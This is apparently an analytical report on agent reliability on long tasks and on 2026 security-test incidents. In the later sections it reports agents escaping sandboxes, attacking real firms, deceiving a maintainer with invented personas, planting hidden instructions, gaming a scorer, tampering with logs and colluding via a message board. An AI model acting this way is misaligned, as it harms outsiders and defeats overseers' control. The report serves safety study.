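Length alone doesn't explain the failures. Fang and colleagues counted the tokens a model has to go through to gather the evidence for one question. In one format, the tools returned short lists and the game lasted hundreds of rounds. In the other they returned full lists, so fewer rounds filled the same space. With every record at 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy still varied widely:

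| Format | Subject of the question | Tokens needed to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lists, fewer rounds | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Short lists, many rounds | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Short lists, many rounds | Tool results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Full lists, fewer rounds | Tool results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy fell as answers required more tokens. But these are only four averages from one model, and the questions about tool results also differed in kind. Some asked for the exact position of an entry, where a near miss counts as wrong. The number of rounds also varied, and long tasks may go wrong because they involve many steps as well as many tokens.

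Models also did better with familiar material. The researchers made a version that replaced the Pokémon and their attributes with codes such as "Item_84". In shorter records with the real names, GPT-4.1 got 30 to 40% of the questions about which candidate fits right, but nearly every model scored close to zero with the codes. Some of the apparent skill at using context was therefore knowledge of Pokémon. Similarly, an agent may handle a long record of ordinary accounting better than an equally long record in a format not covered in its training.

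### One million tokens since 2024

Google announced a window of one million tokens for Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, initially as a limited preview. Willison called it a big step up from Gemini 1.0, which took about 30,000. OpenAI matched that length with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4 that August. Gemini 4 Argon, released in September 2026, still has a window of one million, and so does the November release described in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Larger windows exist but haven't become standard among the leading models. Meta claimed ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in 2025, and Fang and colleagues ran Grok 4.1 at two million.

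Models can now write more at once than they used to. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *Gemini 4能追回多少？* (2026) that Gemini 4 Argon can output up to a million tokens, compared with 64,000 for the previous Gemini generation and 128,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

Meanwhile, agents have improved a great deal. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 24.7% in June 2026 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of research tasks written by scientists, and that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in September. Both models have million-token context windows. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the score of Google's top model rose from 30 to 53 on the same version of the Intelligence Index in about seven months, partly because of stronger agentic ability.

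So agents got much better without larger windows. But the usable part of the window grew too, so their improvement doesn't show that reasoning depth had been limiting them. On the million-token Graphwalks search, Anthropic's score rose from 68.1 with Opus 4.8 to 79.4 with Mythos 5. Training also changed between these models, and developers got better at managing what goes into the window. The public scores don't show how much each change contributed.

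### Working on more than the window holds

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic let Mythos 5 use up to ten million tokens per question, ten times its context window, and compacted the context whenever it reached 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the window. The model scored 88.0%. Compacting this early presumably saves money and keeps the text short enough for the model to read reliably.

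The summary may leave out even the user's instructions, and the agent may not realise it, because models are poor at noticing what is missing. Memory files preserve the facts the agent chooses to write down, even after a restart. But the agent has to guess what it will need later, remember to open the file and trust what it finds there. If it once noted the wrong bank account for supplier 114, it may keep paying that account for months.

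*Retrieval* leaves the documents outside the window and fetches only the passages that best match a query. Chroma's chat experiment suggests how much this can help when it fetches the right 300 tokens. Retrieval works badly when the agent needs every relevant passage, or when the crucial one doesn't resemble the query. For example, a query about a supplier may miss a warning about a fraudster that doesn't name the supplier.

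Fang and colleagues compared a plain Qwen3-30B model with the same model attached to standard retrieval or one of three memory systems. The plain model read the whole record and did better at most lengths. The puzzles need every clue, and the researchers think the add-ons lost some of them, partly because the software handled machine-formatted lists poorly. They used the systems' standard settings and a fairly small model, so a better-tuned system might do well. Still, the result suggests that these methods work better for looking things up than for deducing answers from a complete set of facts.

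An agent with programming tools can sometimes avoid the problem. If the Graphwalks links were in a file, it could write a ten-line program to follow them, and the program would be as accurate with a million links as with a hundred. Scores for a model without tools therefore understate what an agent can do with data that a program can search. But a program finds only what the agent thought to look for.

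A *subagent* is a second copy of a model, or a different model, that the main agent starts with a fresh context window. It receives instructions for one part of the job and returns only its answer, so the main agent doesn't have to read the thousands of tokens in between. On BrowseComp, Anthropic reached 93.3% with subagents, but used more tokens.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested when it helps an agent to hand part of a task to a subagent. Their agents had packages of written instructions for such parts, and either loaded a package into the main window or passed it to a subagent. With stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, using subagents reduced the largest amount of text in any single window on more than 80% of tasks. It also improved results, but only when the package spelled out what the subagent needed to know and what it should return. Ordinary packages written by people rarely did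 this, and loading them into the main window worked at least as well as using subagents. The researchers derived the clearer packages from successful runs on the same tasks, so handing over unfamiliar work would probably be less effective.

In these set-ups, a subagent receives only what the main agent passes on. In Anthropic's version, it doesn't see the original task. The invoice agent might read a warning that someone is impersonating supplier 114, then, without mentioning the warning, ask a subagent to check an invoice against the supplier's file. If the impostor has already changed the file, the subagent will report a match.

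## Do agents fail at long tasks for want of context or of reasoning?

Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster near the end of a month's work, although a colleague had emailed a warning. The agent may never have seen the email, or compaction may have dropped it. The email may have been in the context window, but the agent overlooked it. Or the agent may have considered the warning and drawn the wrong conclusion. More access or a better memory would help only if the email was missing from the window. In the studies so far, agents failed more often because they planned or carried out steps badly than because they lost information. But those studies used models well behind the best of late 2026, and some failures could fit more than one category.

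### How errors compound

With per-step reliability $r$ and independent errors, an agent completes a task of $H$ dependent steps with probability $r^H$. This compounding rule also gives the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

$$H_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln r} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-r}$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Making a tenth as many errors lets an agent do tasks ten times as long, though the two agents' scores on a test of single steps would differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

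Error recovery changes the numbers a lot. If an agent catches and repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes before they affect later steps, its effective reliability becomes

$$r' = 1-(1-r)(1-c)$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time if it fixes none of its mistakes, and 61% of the time if it catches and fixes half of them. If it fixes nine in ten, it finishes 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and fixes none. But an agent can recover only from mistakes that it can notice and undo. A mistyped total will probably be noticed when the ledger doesn't add up, but money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to get back.

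The rule also fits some kinds of harm better than others. A fraud that ends at the first alert requires every step to be correct, but an agent looking for a way through a firewall can fail repeatedly as long as nobody is watching. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of getting in.

### More steps or more text?

Long tasks involve more steps than short ones and also produce more text, so either could explain why agents fail at them. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the two using nine models and 10,664 runs. In three of the four kinds of task, the model had to carry out a series of operations: keeping several account balances up to date, following a variable through a chain of assignments, or applying edits to a short string. In the fourth, it used a tool to walk along a hidden chain where each stop revealed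 the next, so it couldn't plan the route in advance.

Success fell as tasks got longer. The formula $r^H$ described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden cliff did in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, performance held up until some critical length and then collapsed. The tool task produced the steepest falls:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
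|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Every rate in this part of the study is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 15 runs. With so few runs, a score of 13% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 38%. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, scored 7% at four steps and 33% at sixteen, a rise that no compounding rule would predict.

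Mittal then ran the three kinds of task without tools in different formats. In one, the model received one operation per turn and could see the full history. Another kept the same operations and turns but carried forward only a record of the current state and the most recent turns. A third put all the operations into a single prompt.

The models did best with the full history at every length. Mittal found that each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history (a log-odds slope of -0.44) and by half with the shortened one (-0.69). At those rates, an agent that succeeded at 90% of two-step tasks would succeed at about 61% of 32-step tasks with the full history and 36% with the shortened one. With everything in one prompt, the models started lower but declined at about the same rate as with the full history (-0.40).

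Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The experiment counts against the idea that these models had too much text to handle, since giving them less made them worse. But 32 short operations take up very little of a modern context window, so the result doesn't rule out the problems that Chroma and others found at greater lengths. Shortening the history also removed part of the agent's record of its own work. The steeper decline that followed looks like the result of missing information, which supports the case for context breadth. The shortening was also cruder than having a model write a careful summary, so compaction in current agents may do less damage.

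Because the models had the full history and so little text to read, most of the remaining errors were presumably errors of execution. Errors also became more frequent as a run went on. In long runs, the models got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third, and they rarely recovered after a first error. Assuming a fixed $r$ is therefore too optimistic for these agents. In 21% of runs, the model at some point wrote a reply that the software couldn't read as a valid action, a failure that was neither a gap in information nor bad reasoning in the usual sense.

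The study's projections for well-known benchmarks need more caution. Mittal takes the average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of a hundred. But $0.61^8$ is only about 2%, and $0.61^{100}$ is practically zero. Averaging success rates over different models and tasks could produce numbers similar to Mittal's. For example, two agents with reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.23 also average 0.61, but their average success rate is 46% at eight steps and 18% at a hundred, nearly all of it from the more reliable agent. An average reliability is therefore a poor guide to how any particular agent will perform on a long task.

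All the tasks were synthetic, and the three commercial models were small or old: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The finding that reliability never reaches 100% probably still holds for newer models, but they clearly don't collapse within sixteen steps, since current agents finish software tasks that take a skilled person days.

Vending-Bench, an earlier benchmark that Backlund and Petersson published in early 2025, tested the context explanation over much longer runs. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business, where it orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. A full run can use more than 20 million tokens. Every model failed in some runs, by misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or getting stuck in strange loops from which it rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear correlation with the point at which the context window filled up,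 so a full window probably wasn't the trigger. But an agent that forgot an order may still have failed to use information that was in its window.

### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, looked for the causes of failure by reading agents' failed attempts. Their benchmark, HORIZON, takes tasks that agents can do and lengthens them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. For the web and operating-system tasks, they started only with ones GPT-5-mini had always solved. They also tested database queries and a simulated two-armed robot. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

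As tasks grew longer, the success rate held up or declined slowly, then dropped sharply at a point that depended on the kind of task. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. Over all 3,132 runs, the agents succeeded 36.3% of the time.

That left 1,995 failed runs, too many for people to read closely. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort them into seven categories:

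- *Planning error*: the agent chooses the wrong steps, the wrong order or the wrong action. For example, it deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data.
- *Environment*: something changes or fails and the agent doesn't notice, such as a command that the system refused.
- *Instruction*: the instruction is vague, or the agent misses part of it.
- *Memory limitation*: earlier information has dropped out of the window or disappeared in a summary.
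- *Catastrophic forgetting*: an early rule is still in the window but the agent stops following it.
- *False assumption*: the agent treats a guess as a fact.
- *History error accumulation*: the agent keeps building on an early mistake.

The two models failed in noticeably different ways:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| Environment or instruction | 14.3% | 49.0% |
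| Memory limitation | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Catastrophic forgetting or false assumption | 2.5% | 4.4% |

Memory limitation is the clearest case of missing information, and planning error is the closest match to wrong reasoning. In most environment and instruction failures, the agent had the information but didn't use it, because it could read the refusal or the condition. The match isn't exact, since an instruction that never defines "active customer" leaves information out. Sorted this way, about two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's failures came from wrong reasoning and just under a fifth from missing information. Almost none of Claude Sonnet 4's failures came from missing information, and up to half may have come from not using information it had.

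The robot tasks give the clearest evidence that reasoning is the limit. The agent received the list of possible actions and the location of every object, then wrote a plan. It had very little to find or remember, yet planning errors made up 94.9% of the failures. In a typical error, the agent told an arm to pick up a second cube while the arm was still holding the first. Failures on operating-system tasks, which involve long series of commands and outputs, had the most mixed causes. Planning errors made up 36.7%, instruction failures 25.9%, environment failures 17.3% and memory limitations 15.1%.

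The general pattern in these percentages is probably right, but differences of a few points mean nothing. The model's labels agreed well with one human's on 40 failed runs, with a *kappa* of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts agreed with each other less well, at 0.61. The published breakdowns are also slightly inconsistent. The shares by model imply that planning errors caused about 57% of all failures, the shares by kind of task imply about 51%, and Claude's column adds up to 102%.

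A deeper problem is that a label identifies the mistake but not always its cause. In one of the paper's illustrative traces, a shopping agent reads that a cancelled order cost $365.42, then keeps going to the video games page until it runs out of steps. In another, the agent has read the same total and goes looking for it again. The paper attributes the first failure to an early mistake that persisted and the second to a lost memory, though the agent behaves in nearly the same way in both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a planning error can stem from a forgotten rule. Some of the planning failures may therefore be failures to use the context.

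### How METR measures long tasks

Newer models can handle much longer tasks, and the best-known measure of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It introduced the time horizon in 2025, when Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a set of tasks and then had models attempt the same ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight attempts per model at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

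$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR (2026), the 80% horizon on the same curve is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours.

METR's curve differs from the compounding rule, under which every hour of human work carries the same risk of error. For tasks four times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, the compounding rule gives a success rate of 6%, while METR's curve gives 20% with a $\beta$ of 1.

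These are some of the estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, together with a later one for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
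| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The January figures are from before METR corrected a fitting mistake that March. The Opus 4.6 figure is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra has reached a horizon of about a work week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two models in HORIZON, was 75 minutes, so we may not learn much about how GPT-6 Astra fails from how Sonnet 4 does.

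The intervals are wide because hard tasks are scarce. METR's January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that errors in the human times could plausibly raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the speed of progress is much better established than any one model's horizon.

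It is also unclear what human completion time measures. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. If human time simply counted dependent steps, the fifteenfold increase from 2 to 30 minutes should make tasks noticeably harder, so task length is at best a loose proxy for reasoning depth.

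METR's own explanation of the trend still favours depth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for single steps. It attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In the compounding rule, those gains raise both $r$ and $c$. But longer tasks also tend to produce more files and output, and a model that keeps better track of them will also make fewer mistakes. A time horizon alone can't distinguish that improvement from better reasoning.

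### Real work

A benchmark task generally has to include the information needed to solve it, since human experts have to solve it too. Office work often depends on things nobody wrote down, so missing information could matter more there.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Much of what held agents back a year earlier has gone. We can't tell from the score why agents still fail, because a client would reject a bad floor plan whether the agent had overlooked a measurement in the brief or made a mistake in the geometry.

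Agents do worse on other tests of real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and general capability scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

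One possible reason agents fail at long tasks is weaker judgment. In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests, an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a model misjudges the quality of an argument it can read in full, access to more files is unlikely to help much.

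Agents may also fail at long tasks because they were never told things an employee knows, such as which customer complains about late reports or why the team gave up on a method last spring. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. A company could test whether context or reasoning is the problem by rerunning the failed tasks, first with a full briefing from the employee who set them, and then with a stronger model and the original request.

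## What do the 2026 testing incidents show about access and capability?

In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during security tests. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, Anthropic's agents had it by mistake, and OpenAI's agents got online even though OpenAI had cut them off from the internet. Although unplanned as a comparison, the incidents show what different models did with the same access and how well an owner could withhold it.

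The tasks were similar in all three cases. An agent had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, often called a *flag*. The chance that such a run harms an outsider is roughly

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{access}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

If access, propensity or capability is zero, so is the risk. Propensity determines how often an agent with access attempts something harmful, and capability determines how often the attempt works. In a sealed environment, though, access isn't a separate factor, because an agent that is willing and able to break out can gain it.

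### AISI left the internet open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave them the open internet, as a human attacker would have. It also switched off the *cyber classifiers*, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, and their review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs:

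| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also sent harmful files and misleading messages to real people, and tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it believes some of these attempts came close to succeeding and failed because someone was alert.

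All 122 runs had the same open connection, and 112 were clean, so access wasn't sufficient for harm. The clean record of the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks, because each had only about nine runs. A model that misbehaved in 5% of its runs would still have a 63% chance of nine clean runs.

The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol is more informative, though the runs weren't independent. If they had been, and the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a split this lopsided against Mythos 5 would occur only about 2% of the time. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so the nine runs weren't nine separate decisions to misbehave.

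The task itself also played a part. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and near-impossible tasks may push models towards more extreme methods. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so this can't be the whole explanation. AISI hadn't told any of the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

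AISI did no matching runs with the internet off, so its results don't measure how much internet access raised the risk. Still, an agent without a connection can't write to a stranger unless it first breaks out of its sandbox, and none of these agents tried to.

### Anthropic left it open by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents this search found. A fourth came to light in August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

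An outside partner had built all the test environments involved. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models mostly treated what they found online as part of the exercise.

- *Claude Opus 4.7* attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, obtained several hundred rows of data and deleted a user's account.
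- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. It used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* accidentally put its practice target out of reach. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then broke into an outsider's machine.

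Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which supports the view that access limits danger more than reasoning ability does. The models' methods also support it. Anthropic reports that in the three incidents it had found by July, the models used basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. It considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its impact, although Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models. A model well short of the best available could do real damage when it had access.

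The number of runs is weaker evidence of how often access leads to harm. Six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the first three incidents, a far lower rate than AISI's 10 in 122. But Anthropic chose those runs because Claude could have got online in them, and it doesn't report how many had a connection. If most had none, the rate among the connected runs would be much higher.

The Mythos 5 incident also required considerable reasoning depth. The run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and the model kept to the same plan through two compactions. It had settled on that plan by about action 70 but didn't publish the package until around action 1,400, after many failed attempts to open the account it needed. Many of the steps in between were new attempts at the same thing, and a failure did little more than delay the agent. This made the run easier to complete than a chain of 1,300 dependent steps,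 which an agent with 99.9% per-step reliability would finish only 27% of the time. A less persistent model with the same connection might still have given up.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were also *reckless*, meaning they kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm, and that they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Both are problems of propensity, which better isolation would have hidden without fixing.

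### Different models with the same access

Anthropic simulated parts of the incidents to compare how eight of its models tended to behave. In one scenario, an agent had to capture a flag, but the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another scenario, the agent had ordinary programming work that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the isolated computer it worked on.

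| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Propensity is the most likely explanation for the differences between the models. They had much the same simulated access, and capability doesn't explain the differences well. Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in the table, yet it took a severely harmful action less than half as often as Mythos 5 and never tried to leave the sandbox. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave most often.

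With everything else unchanged, replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in the flag scenario would reduce the risk about as much as cutting off internet access in three out of five runs.

The percentages are less reliable, because an automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in normal use. Models that concluded their surroundings were simulated were also right. Anthropic is cautious even about the exact ranking. But Mythos 5 also stood out in AISI's tests on the live internet, so its position at the top of the first column is probably not just a result of the simulation.

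Another Anthropic experiment changed a model's propensity more directly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a variant of Opus 4.8 on 80 environments in which it could score well by cheating (*reward hacking*). Anthropic then put the variant in a simplified version of the attack by OpenAI's agents, with exploits made easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. None of the eight ordinary models, including Opus 4.8, carried out the attack, but the variant did in 38% of runs. The extra training may have altered its skills a little, but that is unlikely to account for the difference when the exploits were so easy.

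### OpenAI's agents got out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on a security benchmark called ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had disabled internet access in the sandboxes but let them connect to an internal service that supplied software packages and was itself online. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet, although OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, internet access was outside the agents' contextual capabilities but within their reachable ones, because they were good enough at finding flaws.

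Repairs also failed to contain the agents, as the capability view predicts. Heavy agent activity took down the package service on 4 July. OpenAI then blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but by 8 July the agents were online again by new means. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face and gained control of some of its servers. By 19 July they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

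Access still mattered a great deal once the agents were out. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet, and some read the benchmark's paper and code to learn how its scoring worked. They also shared discoveries on an improvised message board inside the package service, so an agent could read about a flaw it might never have found itself. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data. Access to the board replaced some of the reasoning an agent would otherwise have had to do. Sol's part in the attack also suggests that its cleaner record in AISI's tests wasn't due to a lack of skill.

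Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were involved, all in separate sandboxes. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

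A barrier is much weaker against this many agents, because only one has to find a way out, and a shared message board can let the others use it too. Testing a single agent would therefore understate what the group can reach.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the independent reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The agents had first reached the internet in late May, so the account of the original breakout comes from OpenAI, not the reviewers.

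OpenAI found that agents using very high reasoning effort drove most of the incident. This fits the idea that deeper reasoning makes agents more dangerous, although agents that reason for longer also have more time to try things. A lack of ability contributed too. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents could break into a company but couldn't solve the tasks they were given, and a model that could solve them might have had less reason to cheat.

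The agents also differed in what they were inclined to do. Some read the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and standard instructions. Some of that drop may come from different tools rather than a weaker inclination, because the software also determines what the model can do.

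### Why the comparison is only rough

Internet access lets an agent both read more and do more, so these incidents can't show how much each contributed. AISI had opened the connection so that its agents could download tools, but the agents did harm by sending messages, files and code. Most of those actions would have been impossible if the agents had only been able to download, which suggests that what they could do was more dangerous than what they could read. But OpenAI had tried a similar restriction with its package service, and its agents turned the restricted connection into a general one. Reading also led directly to further access when they found the exposed credentials.

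The usual safeguards were off in all three cases, so the results exaggerate what the same models would do as ordinary products. Anthropic checked its filters against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all of them, and the automatic checks in Claude Code would have stopped two. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both companies made these assessments after they already knew about the attacks.

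An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that responders traced it to agents using a message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Fortune reports that OpenAI then took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face.

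The tasks were also offensive security work. An agent already ordered to break into one computer needs only a small misjudgment to break into the wrong one, whereas the invoice agent has no such orders. But the problem also appeared in the sandbox scenario, which involved ordinary programming, and where most of the models tried to get out in a substantial share of runs. Those tasks were impossible without crossing the boundary, though, and we don't know how often office agents face such tasks.

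### What the organisations changed

Anthropic paused its security tests and made isolation the default. It now asks outside testers to run them in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks testers to have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, before the real runs. AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, and its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. OpenAI is redesigning its networks so that breaking into one service isn't enough to reach the internet.

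Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI are also trying to make agents less likely to attempt something harmful. Anthropic and AISI now check that a task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic also wants prompts to include an instruction not to use the internet, instead of the earlier statement that the model had no access. That statement was false in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and an instruction still applies if the isolation fails. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

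Anthropic has also built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Whenever OpenAI trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

More cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing restricted data and working around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. Southern's *Anthropic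 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.
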